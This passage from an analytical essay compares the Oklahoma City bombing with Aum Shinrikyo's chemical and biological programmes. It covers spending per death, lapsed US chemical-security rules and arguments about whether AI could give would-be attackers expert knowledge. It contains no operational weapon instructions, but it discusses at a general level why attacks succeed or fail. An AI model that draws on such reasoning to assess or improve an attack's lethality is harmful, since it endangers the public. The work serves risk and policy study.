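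Sources agree less on the number of people injured. The FBI's *Terror Hits Home* gives the figure as "several hundred", and the total depends, as in Tokyo, on whether it includes minor injuries. The explosion damaged or destroyed more than 300 other buildings in a 48-block area.

About a third of the Murrah Building collapsed, with upper floors falling onto the ones below, and this very probably caused much of the loss of life. Some 45% of the people in the building died. The explosion damaged hundreds of surrounding buildings, but only five people died in those buildings and the streets. However, the Murrah Building was also the closest to the bomb, so these counts cannot show how many people the blast would have killed if the building had stayed up.

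The death toll also depended on the building. The same two men with the same bomb might have killed far fewer people if the building had not collapsed. Using 168 deaths in a threat model as the normal result of two people's skill and money would therefore overstate what such attackers can do.

### Arrest and trials

A state trooper stopped McVeigh's car 77 minutes after the explosion, about 78 miles north of the building, because it had no licence plate. He arrested McVeigh for carrying a concealed, loaded gun, and McVeigh went to a county jail, where nobody connected him with the bombing.

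Meanwhile, on 20 April, investigators found the truck's rear axle. Its identification number led them to a rental shop in Junction City, Kansas, where employees described the customer. FBI agents showed a sketch around the town, and staff at a local motel supplied McVeigh's name. When the FBI looked him up on 21 April, it found he was already in custody. Nichols surrendered the same day. The traffic stop was lucky, but the FBI had McVeigh's name within two days without it.

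Agents conducted more than 28,000 interviews and followed about 43,000 leads. The court moved the trial to Denver because feelings about the case were so strong in Oklahoma. In June 1997 a jury convicted McVeigh on all 11 counts. Eight of them were for murder, because the federal murder charges covered only the eight federal agents who died. The government executed him on 11 June 2001.

In December 1997 another jury found Nichols guilty of conspiracy and involuntary manslaughter. The Tenth Circuit (1999) upheld his life sentence and an order to pay $14.5 million in restitution. Oklahoma also charged him with murder. Fortier testified against McVeigh in a deal with prosecutors. He pleaded guilty to four counts, some for weapons offences, and received 12 years in prison.

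### Was McVeigh a "lone wolf"?

The two convicted bombers count as lone wolves under Righetti's definition, but the term fits McVeigh badly in its everyday sense of one man acting in secret. He had a partner for most of the plot. He told two friends what he meant to do, took one of them to see the target and tried to recruit him. He also spent two years at gun shows among people who shared much of his anger.

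It is still disputed whether more people took part. Linder argues in *The Oklahoma City Bombing and the Trial of Timothy McVeigh* that "compelling evidence" points to significant roles for others whom the government never charged. Much of this evidence concerns Elohim City, a compound on the Arkansas-Oklahoma border founded by a white supremacist. McVeigh visited at least twice, and he phoned the compound two weeks before the attack, just after calling a truck rental company. An informant there told the ATF, the federal firearms agency, that two men from the compound had begun visiting Oklahoma City in November 1994 to look at possible targets. Several witnesses also said they had seen McVeigh with an unidentified man in the days before the bombing.

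Each of these points has an innocent explanation or is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody knows what McVeigh said on the telephone. Witnesses' memories of strangers are often wrong, and the sightings support several incompatible stories. The most detailed account of a larger conspiracy comes from the two death-row inmates, and Linder himself grants that there are doubts about such a book's credibility. McVeigh denied that others had helped. In a polygraph test he was reportedly judged truthful about his own role but "evasive" about other people's, which is also weak evidence.

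The courts did not settle whether anyone else took part in the bombing. McVeigh's lawyers wanted to present testimony that others might have carried out the attack, but the trial judge excluded it. CBS News' *Timothy McVeigh Loses Appeal* reports that the appeal court rejected their complaint about this. The court was deciding whether McVeigh had received a fair trial.

McVeigh's contacts with extremists at the Elohim City compound are reasonably well documented, but there is much less evidence that any of them helped with the bombing. Two is therefore best read as the minimum number of bombers. If several residents did help, the case would be evidence about small extremist networks, and researchers who study lone actors would have to stop counting it.

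### Who could have given the plot away?

The Fortiers were best placed to stop the attack. They knew the target, the motive and the intended date, but did not warn the authorities. Michael Fortier shared much of McVeigh's politics, and his dealings in stolen guns probably gave him another reason to avoid the police. McVeigh's sister Jennifer knew less. He told her that "something big" would happen in April and asked her to stop writing to him in case she incriminated herself. If she had reported this, the police would have had little to act on.

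A second opportunity may have come through the informant at Elohim City. Her reports alarmed the ATF, which planned a raid on the compound but called it off after meeting with the FBI and federal prosecutors in February 1995. Famous Trials calls it "a real possibility" that the raid would have prevented the bombing. That depends almost entirely on whether anyone at the compound was part of the plot, which remains unsettled. McVeigh and Nichols did not live there, and agents might have found nothing that led to them.

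The two men also committed a burglary and an armed robbery in different states. Neither looked like preparation for terrorism, and apparently nobody linked the two crimes until after the attack.

Few people were watching anti-government extremists on the right before the Oklahoma City bombing. Djangi writes that federal agencies had concentrated for decades on violence from the left, and that the 1993 World Trade Center bombing then drew their attention to foreign threats. Even after the Oklahoma City explosion, many reporters and officials assumed that the attackers came from the Middle East. An FBI official later said that the bureau had been working on fewer than 100 domestic terrorism cases before the bombing and about 1,000 afterwards. That increase reflects the FBI's greater attention and does not mean that there were ten times as many plots.

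At least two people outside the conspiracy knew the Oklahoma City bombing was coming, and it still succeeded. That is a discouraging sign of how likely people are to stop an attack, but one case can't show how often friends and relatives keep quiet. When they speak up in time, there is no bombing, so far fewer people hear about the plot.

### Controls on explosive materials

Two federal measures from 2007, neither of which is in force, dealt with materials that terrorists could turn into explosives or other weapons. They came 12 years after the bombing and six years after the attacks of September 2001, so they were not a direct reaction to Oklahoma City.

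The larger of the two was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By 2023 it covered about 3,200 facilities that officials considered high-risk, out of about 45,000 chemical facilities in the country. These sites had to write security plans, accept inspections and have their staff checked for terrorist ties.

Congress had to renew the programme periodically, and in July 2023 it failed to do so. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for renewal, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage just before the Senate left for its summer break (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). Eighteen months later the government withdrew a planned revision of the programme's rules (Chemical Facility Security News, *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM*, 2025).

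More than three years after the programme lapsed, Congress has not restored it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the consequences in September 2026. Its report, *Chemical Security*, records that companies now decide for themselves how much security they need. Officials told the auditors that they had not formally assessed the effects. They and the companies agreed that the most serious loss was staff vetting, because only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist.

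The value of that vetting is debatable. It covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. It cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 for each person found. Being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone was plotting an attack, but the checks may also have deterred an unknown number of people from applying for jobs. GAO recommended that DHS offer voluntary vetting, but DHS refused. GAO concedes that a voluntary scheme without a legal framework could raise complex problems.

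The DHS agency responsible also has fewer people working on chemical security, down from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. It still offers companies training and advice but has cut most of its on-site assessments.

Even at full strength, vetting the staff of chemical plants would have done little to stop McVeigh and Nichols, who did not work at one. The second measure is more relevant to their case. In December 2007 Congress ordered DHS to regulate sales of a widely used farm chemical that terrorists could misuse. Sellers would have had to keep records and report any theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it, according to Security Magazine. We cannot know whether such a rule would have exposed the plot in 1994, but it might at least have given investigators a reason to ask questions before the attack.

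DHS published a proposed rule in 2011 but never completed it. In 2019 the department sought comments on a technical study and planned to issue a revised proposal. The Federal Register still listed the rule among active proposals in February 2024. By September 2025, DHS had moved it to "long-term actions" in its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025), with the date of the next step "To Be Determined". The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would cut $40 million and 178 posts from chemical security. The administration gave the delay in carrying out the 2007 order as one reason for the cuts (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

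## Why did two men with little money kill more people than Aum?

McVeigh and Nichols used an old and well-understood kind of weapon against a building full of people, and it worked the first time. Aum put much of its effort into weapons that hardly any private group had tried to make, and most of its attempts harmed nobody. Differences in targets and luck widened the gap in deaths. How much of that gap is due to knowledge matters for assessing AI-enabled threats, because knowledge is what an AI system could most easily supply.

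### The two cases side by side

Two entries in the table below need explanation. Righetti cites an estimate from a 2006 account of the cult that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. This is a secondary estimate, not an audited total. *Mass Casualties in the Oklahoma City Bombing* (2004) counts 759 people hurt in Oklahoma City, including the 168 who died, which leaves 591 injured survivors. The US Office for Victims of Crime's *Bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building* gives 853 injured.

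| | Aum Shinrikyo | Oklahoma City bombers |
|---|---|---|
| People | About a dozen who carried out attacks; a science ministry of more than 300 | Two convicted; two friends who knew of the plan |
| Money | About $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, in today's dollars | About $5,000 at the time, or some $10,000 today; uncertain |
| Time | About five years, with a break | About seven months |
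| Expertise | A chemist, a virologist and medical doctors, all new to weapons work | Ordinary army service, published books and some practice |
| Deaths | 22 in the two sarin attacks | 168 |
| Injured survivors | About 5,900 to 6,800 | 591 to 853 |
| What limited the harm | Harmless biological material; fear of police raids; haste before the Tokyo attack | One bomb at one building; McVeigh's arrest the same morning |

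Aum also killed people outside the two sarin attacks. Courts convicted Asahara in 13 cases, and the list published by Japan's Ministry of Justice includes eight more deaths. Seven of these victims died by strangling, suffocation or an overdose of anaesthetic. The eight deaths bring Aum's total to 30, less than a fifth of the number killed in Oklahoma City.

Although Aum killed fewer people than McVeigh and Nichols did, it injured around ten times as many. As in Tokyo, most of the injuries in Oklahoma City were probably minor, since only 83 survivors had to stay in hospital, according to *Mass Casualties in the Oklahoma City Bombing*.

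### Spending per death

With these figures, the arithmetic is short:

Aum: $60,000,000 ÷ 22 deaths ≈ $2.7 million per death

Oklahoma City: $10,000 ÷ 168 deaths ≈ $60 per death

Aum therefore spent about 46,000 times as much per person killed. Like the Oklahoma City bombing, the plot of 11 September 2001 was cheap. Righetti puts its cost at about $900,000, again adjusted for inflation. It killed nearly 3,000 people, or about $300 per death.

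The factor of 46,000 is much less reliable than it looks. In a critique of the idea that terrorism is cheap, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that few reliable data exist on what attacks cost. It cited the 2002 bombing of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, which cost $50,000 according to a Jordanian Islamist party. That is ten times the usual figure for Oklahoma City, a far larger attack, which suggests that cost estimates don't all include the same things. If McVeigh's plot cost $50,000 in today's money once the stolen supplies and months of living costs were included, the factor would drop to about 9,000.

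The ratio drops further if we count the injured as well as the dead. Aum then spent roughly $9,400 per casualty and the bombers about $13, a ratio of some 700. It is lower still if we measure effort in working time. A dozen Aum insiders over five years is 720 person-months, or 33 per death, whereas two men over seven months used about a twelfth of a person-month per death. That is a ratio of 400, although it leaves out everyone who worked in Aum's science ministry. The bombers used less money or time per victim on every measure, but the size of their advantage varies by a factor of more than 100.

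### Why the ratio measures so little

The comparison uses a single outcome for each side. If the Murrah Building had stayed standing and the same bomb had killed 20 people, the factor of 46,000 would have been about 5,500, even though the two men would have known and spent the same.

The sums also cover different things. Aum's $60 million paid for years of failure with biological weapons as well as for the sarin, while the Oklahoma City bombers' $10,000 paid for one successful plot. Nobody knows how Aum divided its money, but if a tenth of it went on the sarin, each death cost about $270,000. The Oklahoma City bombing is famous because it worked, so its cost per death is bound to look low. A fairer comparison would set Aum's spending against that of everyone who tried to build a large bomb, including those whose bombs never went off and those the police arrested first, but no such total exists.

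The attackers also had different aims. McVeigh wanted to kill the people who worked in one building. In Matsumoto, Aum was after a few judges, who survived because the wind shifted, according to Fox News. In Tokyo, Aum probably wanted to cause chaos and avert a police raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. Neither Aum attack was simply an attempt to kill as many people as the cult's resources allowed, although the cult plainly didn't care how many bystanders died.

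The most serious objection is that past deaths are a poor guide to what a weapon could do. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 out of 100 programmes like Aum's killed nobody and the last one killed 100,000 people. They would average 1,000 deaths per programme and cost $60,000 per death, about a 45th of the figure for Aum. Someone who had seen only one programme would almost certainly have seen a failure and would conclude that such weapons were a waste of money. That might even be good advice for an attacker, but a government also has to worry about the rare programme that succeeds.

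The figures confirm that Aum did not fail for lack of money. According to estimates that Righetti cites, South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq about $80 million. Aum's total also covers chemical weapons, but it is in the range of what a small state might budget for such a programme. The Oklahoma City bombers' spending was at the very bottom of the $10,000 to $1 million range that he assumes for individuals and very small groups.

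### The choice of weapon

Aum's choice of harder weapons explains the difference better than money does. Danzig's team offered a rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, that conventional bomb makers need days to make their weapons, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The rule covers only the making, so it doesn't conflict with the seven months that McVeigh's plot took. It also fits Aum's results fairly well, since the cult failed with biological weapons and partly succeeded with chemical ones.

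Other groups' experience supports this explanation. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, describes a series of bombs that al-Qaeda in Iraq set off in 2006 and 2007 to spread a poisonous chemical. The CIA officer who led operations against the network told him that the blasts were killing people but the chemical killed no one. The comparison is unusually clean because the same bombs delivered both. The Islamic State later had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but the chemical weapons it made were crude.

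Bergen draws a similar contrast between two attackers in the United States. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Ivins may not have been trying to kill large numbers, so the death toll from his letters is weak evidence of what he could have done. But Mateen's attack shows that an attacker needs very little expertise to kill dozens of people.

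Aum kept pursuing unconventional weapons partly because its leader wanted more than a high death toll. He hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and topple the Japanese government, according to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, published by the University of Maryland. A truck bomb would not have achieved this, and the sarin did not either. McVeigh also had a grand aim, a general uprising, but he pursued it with a weapon he could build. The groups most attracted to unconventional weapons may therefore be the least interested in efficiency, and the low cost of bombs will not necessarily deter them.

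### Reassuring and alarming readings of Aum

Aum's record has persuaded some writers that terrorists are unlikely to manage mass destruction and others that they eventually will.

Bergen holds the first view about the past. He says Aum had "weapons of mass disruption", which cause panic but kill relatively few people. Rosenau had already argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that Aum's failure, despite its resources and motivation, suggested that the requirements for a mass-casualty biological attack are considerable.

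An article in The Strategist, published after Asahara's execution in 2018, made the weaker of two arguments for alarm. It argued that Aum's ability to make large quantities of toxins proved that such weapons are within a private group's reach. That is a poor argument if Bleek is right that the cult probably made little or no toxin.

Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum's chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the cult had nearly completed a sarin plant by late 1994, with the aim of killing an unspecified number of people. Yet Asahara ordered the sarin for the Tokyo attack only on 18 March 1995, two days before his followers released it. Because the attack was rushed, its toll is not a reliable guide to the most that Aum could have done.

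How much worse it could have been is guesswork. The plant was nearly finished, but it was not working. As far as anyone knows, Aum had longer to prepare for Matsumoto, and fewer people died there, although the target was also much smaller. According to the study, the cult never managed to release its weapons with any precision. These points don't refute Danzig, but they make it hard to quantify "more capable".

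In a line that CNAS reproduced from a newspaper column, Danzig's team compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, because many of them turn out to be harmless and some do not. The comparison is statistically sound. If one analyst thinks a group like Aum has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 1 in 2, the first expects it to fail with a probability of 95% and the second with a probability of 50%. Aum's failure therefore favours the first view by less than two to one, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Aum's many attacks add less evidence than their number suggests, because the same people repeated many of the same mistakes.

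But the metaphor assumes that some of the chambers are loaded, which the reassuring camp disputes. The sarin attacks are reasonable evidence that some are loaded for chemical weapons, at least on the scale of tens of deaths. There is no comparable case of a private group killing thousands with a biological weapon. The metaphor also doesn't indicate how many chambers there are, and one loaded chamber in six would be a very different problem from one in 10,000.

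Bleek finds "grounds for both comfort and concern" in the newer evidence about Aum's biological work. Successful bioterrorism seems harder than people often claim, but a less inept group might do better.

His position is too balanced for the case as a whole, but it helps explain why the two camps disagree about the same cult. They are mostly discussing different programmes. Rosenau's argument is about biology, where Aum achieved nothing, and Danzig's warning is strongest for chemistry, where Aum killed 22 people and was expanding. Both views can be accepted, but how far better tools have since closed the gap remains in dispute. According to Fox News, Danzig told his audience in 2011 that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology had raised the risk of small groups killing thousands. Bergen now says something similar about AI.

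### Does knowledge explain the deadlier attacks?

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the more likely danger is that AI will improve conventional attacks. His September 2026 article in Breaking Defense, *Overlooking the obvious*, compares two pairs of attacks. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, and the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed five. The Islamic State's attacks in Paris in November 2015 killed 130, and a shooting in San Bernardino, California, a few weeks later killed 14. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

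| Attack | Deaths | Attackers | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | 2 | 84 |
| Boston, 2013 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Paris, 2015 | 130 | About 10 | 13 |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | 14 | 2 | 7 |

Much of the difference in deaths between Paris and San Bernardino comes from the number of attackers. Paris was about nine times as deadly but involved five times as many attackers, so it killed less than twice as many people per attacker. Getting ten men to act together does take planning and logistics, as Brobst could fairly reply, but the Islamic State also had to find ten men who were willing to do it, some of whom had fought for it in Syria. Access to an AI system would not have given the San Bernardino attackers, a married couple, any more people.

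Planning does not explain the differences in death toll within the Paris attacks either. The same network prepared and equipped all three teams. One team killed 90 people at a concert hall, while another, made up of three suicide bombers at the national football stadium, killed one person besides themselves. In the London bombings of 7 July 2005, also a single plot, one of the bombs on the Underground killed four times as many people as the others, according to the medical study *Human body projectiles implantation in victims of suicide bombings*. If death tolls can differ this much among attackers with the same preparation, a difference between two unrelated attacks is weak evidence that one group was better prepared.

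Comparing Oklahoma City with Boston supports Brobst's argument better, because two men carried out each attack and the weapons were very different. He writes that the Boston bombers followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine, while McVeigh and Nichols drew on military training, manuals and a novel, and that "superior access to information led to a much deadlier result."

The Boston bombers had more access to information than McVeigh did, so a lack of it is probably not why they attempted nothing on the scale of Oklahoma City. They could use search engines, whereas McVeigh bought books, and they had the example of Oklahoma City, which had been famous for 18 years.

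Brobst's argument works better if he means usable knowledge rather than mere access to information. McVeigh had practised, and the Boston bombers may have picked the simplest instructions because they doubted they could follow anything harder. A patient AI adviser might change that. But the attacks also differed in other ways. McVeigh spent months planning to destroy a building he regarded as an enemy headquarters, and his bomb brought down part of it. The Boston bombers attacked a crowd at a street race where medical staff were already on hand, and their bombs killed three people and injured more than 260. The usual count of five deaths includes two police officers who died as a result of the manhunt and the events around it. The two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the gap was due to knowledge.

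Failed attacks provide better evidence for Brobst. He writes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failure, and two London attacks that he doesn't use support the point about incompetence. On 7 July 2005 four men with homemade bombs killed 52 people on the city's transport system. Two weeks later another group tried much the same thing there, but their bombs did not go off properly and killed nobody. The city, the targets and the number of attackers were similar, so technical competence very likely made the difference here.

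Knowledge seems to have more effect on whether a conventional attack works than on how many people a working attack kills. AI advice could still lead to many deaths by turning failures into successes, whether or not developers should guard against it as strictly as they guard against help with CBRN weapons. It is more realistic to guess that some plots that now kill nobody would kill a few people or a few dozen than to assume that the next attack like the Boston Marathon bombing would kill as many as the Oklahoma City bombing did. The total number of deaths would then depend on how many such plots there are.

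## How rare are attackers with both the will and the ability?

Almost anyone who wants to kill strangers with a car can try. A chemical or biological attack also takes expertise, and few people with that expertise want to kill anybody. A common argument about AI risk is that very few people have had both the desire and the ability to cause mass death, and that AI could give expertise to people who have had only the desire.

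### The argument in premises

In *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies published in 2000, Jonathan Tucker noted hundreds of chemical and biological incidents involving non-state actors. He thought none had caused mass casualties, because either the motive or the capability was missing. He evidently didn't count the dozen deaths from Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo as mass casualties. The historian Walter Laqueur had warned that such weapons were becoming easier to get just as more ruthless kinds of fanaticism appeared, but Tucker thought it unclear whether the two trends had converged.

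Holden Karnofsky (2024) applies the idea to AI in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He writes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer would also want to. An AI model that matched a human expert would give everyone with access to it an expert adviser. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) restate this more strongly, as an argument that the population that knows how to make a bioweapon and the population that wishes to use one have "little to no overlap". If both traits are rare, few people will have both, even if the traits are unrelated.

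Amodei goes further and suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would want to kill huge numbers of people only if driven by malice, an intense grievance or instability. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will make the loner as capable as a trained virologist.

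Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Killing very large numbers of people with a chemical or biological weapon takes expertise that few people have.
2. Few people want to do it.
3. Those who want to are mostly not those who have the expertise, either by chance or because the two traits tend to exclude each other.
4. An AI model could advise a novice about as well as a human expert could.
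5. A novice with such advice would have a substantial chance of success.

Therefore wide access to such a model would greatly increase the number of people with both the will and the ability.

The novice in this argument is a fairly ordinary person. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an earlier Karnofsky paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and takes a "substantial" chance to mean something like more than 10%. McVeigh and Nichols spent about six months on their plot and probably much less than $50,000.

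Karnofsky also grants that the risk depends on how well prepared society is. Strict enough controls on key materials might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. There is a separate dispute over whether an AI system's advice can replace laboratory practice. The claims about who has the will and who has the expertise are easier to compare with history.

### Six more cases

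In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, caused an outbreak of food poisoning to influence a local election. A former nurse who ran the commune's medical company supplied the little expertise the plan needed. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that 751 people were poisoned and 45 of them went to hospital. Nobody died. The cult had also looked into deadlier organisms, but it only needed to make voters ill to swing the election.

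Bruce Ivins, the researcher the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had far more ability. He died in 2008, before any trial, and Amodei writes only that he "seems to have" orchestrated the attacks. The letters went to particular journalists and politicians, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

Al-Qaeda had the will, a large organisation and at least one sympathetic scientist. In an interview published in January 1999 and quoted by Tucker, Osama bin Laden said he did not consider it a crime to try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Before September 2001 he met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had lost his job in Pakistan's nuclear programme because of his militant views. Mahmood showed him a sketch of a nuclear bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have suitable material for one, which was almost certainly untrue. Building a weapon takes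 far more than a sketch, and al-Qaeda attacked with hijacked airliners instead.

The Islamic State had a population to tax and some 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world, yet its chemical weapons stayed crude. It used chemical bombs dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, but in a weaker form than armies used in the First World War. Fighting a war on several fronts probably also held back its weapons work.

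Several militants have tried to make ricin, a plant poison. They include Kamel Bourgass, who lived in Britain and had links to al-Qaeda, in 2003, and a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State in Cologne in 2018. In 2025 the Indian authorities arrested a doctor with links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. All three were arrested without having poisoned anyone, so it is impossible to know how far they would have got, but a medical degree like the Indian doctor's doesn't make someone a weapons expert.

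Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a gifted mathematician who gave up his career and lived alone in a cabin. He opposed modern technology, so he sent bombs to people he associated with it. The bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, and the FBI took nearly 20 years to catch him. He was patient and clever enough to be very dangerous, but he mostly chose his victims one at a time.

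### Sorting the cases

The table places these attackers, together with Aum and the Oklahoma City bombers, by what they wanted and what they could do.

| Attackers | Will to kill large numbers | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees | Weak; they wanted people ill | Enough for common bacteria | 751 ill, none dead |
| Ivins | Doubtful | High | 5 dead |
| Kaczynski | Weak; he picked individuals | Moderate, with bombs | 3 dead |
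| Al-Qaeda | Strong | Very low with CBRN weapons, high with conventional means | Nearly 3,000 dead on 11 September 2001, none from CBRN weapons |
| Islamic State | Strong | Low with chemical weapons, high with conventional ones | Crude chemical attacks; 130 dead in Paris from guns and bombs |
| Ricin plotters | Unclear, perhaps strong | Low | None harmed |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Strong | Some with chemical weapons, almost none with biological ones | 22 dead in the sarin attacks |
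| McVeigh and Nichols | Strong, against one building | High enough with a conventional bomb | 168 dead |

None of these plotters combined a strong will to kill large numbers of people with high ability in CBRN weapons. Aum came closest, with chemical weapons. McVeigh and Nichols had the will, but their ability was limited to building a bomb, which more people can do.

This pattern supports the argument less than it seems to, because historians judge will and ability largely by the outcome. When determined attackers fail, historians conclude that they lacked ability, and when a skilled attacker kills only a few people, they suspect that he didn't want to kill more. If Ivins had killed 5,000 people, nobody would doubt that he wanted to kill many. Tucker's summary, that either motive or capability was missing in each case, has the same problem, because almost any failure can be made to fit it.

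A fairer test would use only what someone could have known beforehand. An observer in 1993 with a list of Aum's members, their degrees and the cult's bank balance would probably have concluded that it had both the will and the ability, but would have been wrong about its ability to make biological weapons. So either real expertise is rarer than relevant degrees, or a group needs other things besides expertise.

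Tucker also acknowledges that unsuccessful attacks can go unnoticed. Newspapers do not report an attack that makes nobody visibly ill, as happened with Aum's releases in 1990. There may therefore have been more people with a strong will to attack but little ability than the known cases suggest, which would make easily available expertise more worrying.

### Engineers, graduates and terrorists

Several violent groups contain many people with technical training, which is evidence that the will to kill and technical ability do not exclude each other.

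In *The Madrassa Scapegoat*, Bergen and Pandey (2006) tested the popular belief that Islamic religious schools produce terrorists. They studied 79 men behind five major attacks on Western targets: the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the bombings of two US embassies in Africa in 1998, the attacks of September 2001, the Bali nightclub bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of July 2005. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. At least 21 of the men therefore had some technical education.

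For a paper on a wider group, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009) summarises an event where Hertog presented the results. Members were four times as likely as the general population to have had higher education, and about 44% of those whose subject was known had a background in engineering.

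Amodei anticipates this objection and replies that if a successful attack takes a lot of ability, those who succeed must have it, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated among people in general. He compares this with crimes that need little ability, such as school shootings, which less capable people commit.

His reply works well against Bergen and Pandey, who studied five attacks that succeeded, but less well against Gambetta and Hertog. They also collected 265 names of extremists who lived in Western countries, including people who had only plotted an attack. In *Engineers of Jihad*, they report that graduates in general were not over-represented among these Western extremists, but engineers were still over-represented among those with degrees.

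Engineers were virtually absent from violent left-wing groups. A bomb takes the same skill whatever the bomber believes, so if engineers were overrepresented elsewhere because their skills helped attacks succeed, left-wing groups should have had them too. Gambetta and Hertog's later book of the same title finds that social scientists and humanities students were prominent on the left. This suggests that the link between education and violent motives varies with ideology, rather than being a single correlation that AI could break.

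In a talk, Hertog pointed to frustration among people whose prestigious degrees had led to little in countries where development had failed as a reason engineers join Islamist groups. When an interviewer for Good Authority asked whether the groups simply recruit engineers because they are useful, he and Gambetta didn't accept that as the explanation. If frustration does play a part, a technical education can sometimes contribute to the grievance, which is close to the opposite of Amodei's picture of the contented expert.

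The lists of violent Islamists show that university training and a willingness to kill strangers often go together, at least in some movements. They don't show that virologists are prone to terrorism, since an engineer knows no more about growing a virus than a lawyer does. They are also weak evidence about the apocalyptic sects and lone attackers that worry Amodei most.

### How small is the overlap?

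The number of people with the expertise is also disputed. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Karnofsky gives a figure of about 30,000. He takes it from testimony to the US Congress on how many people could make a flu virus from published information, and adds that its source was relatively worried about the risk and that others might choose a lower figure. Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two estimates for the United States alone. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities are capable, and up to three times as many if private companies are included. Michael Montague, a biologist, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one practical step is and whether anyone would notice the work.

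Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many people want to cause mass death. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He said that most people are busy and "don't want to do terrorism."

Some arithmetic helps to show how much the supposed correlation matters. In the threat model from the first section, a stood for the share of willing people who have the means. It can be split in two:

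a = c × k

Here c is the share of all adults who have the means, and k is how many times as likely a willing person is to have them as an average adult. If will and ability are unrelated, k is 1. It is less than 1 if they are negatively correlated, as Amodei argues, and more than 1 if willing people are unusually well trained.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in the world want to cause mass death, and that 30,000 of its 6 billion adults could do so, which is 1 in 200,000. The expected number of people with both is then:

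no link (k = 1): 10,000 × 1/200,000 = 0.05

willing people a tenth as likely to be able (k = 0.1): 0.005

willing people four times as likely to be able (k = 4): 0.2

In all three cases the expected number is less than one person. If AI then gave the means to just 1 in 100 of the willing, 100 people would have both the will and the ability, which is 500 to 20,000 times as many. Most of Amodei's conclusion would therefore hold without the negative correlation. The evidence on engineers would cut the increase by a factor of a few, which is small compared with the uncertainty in everything else.

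However, this estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI could give 1 willing person in 100 the means to attack. Those means include expertise as well as the materials and organisation that Kempkey and colleagues count as separate barriers. If only 1 willing person in a million could overcome all three barriers, the 10,000 would yield 0.01 capable attackers, and AI would have changed very little.

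### Groups can recruit what they lack

In the argument about two populations, will and ability are traits of a single person, but a group can combine a leader's will with a recruit's ability. If 1 adult in 200,000 is capable, a random group of 10,000 people, about the size of Aum's Japanese membership, has a 5% chance of including at least one capable person, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a group of two.

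Aum combined will and ability much more often than chance would predict, at least in chemistry, because it sought out scientists. It also made some of them willing to kill. Tsuchiya reportedly joined for the laboratories, and Nakagawa's anguish after the Sakamoto murders suggests that he was not a willing killer when he joined. An organisation with a persuasive leader can therefore increase the number of capable people who are willing to commit mass murder.

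Easier access to expertise would help a group like Aum, which had ways of finding experts, less than it would help one or two people with no organisation. This weakens the case for using Aum as the main example of what AI might do. The better historical comparison would be a pair like McVeigh and Nichols if they had wanted a biological weapon, though there is no sign that they did.

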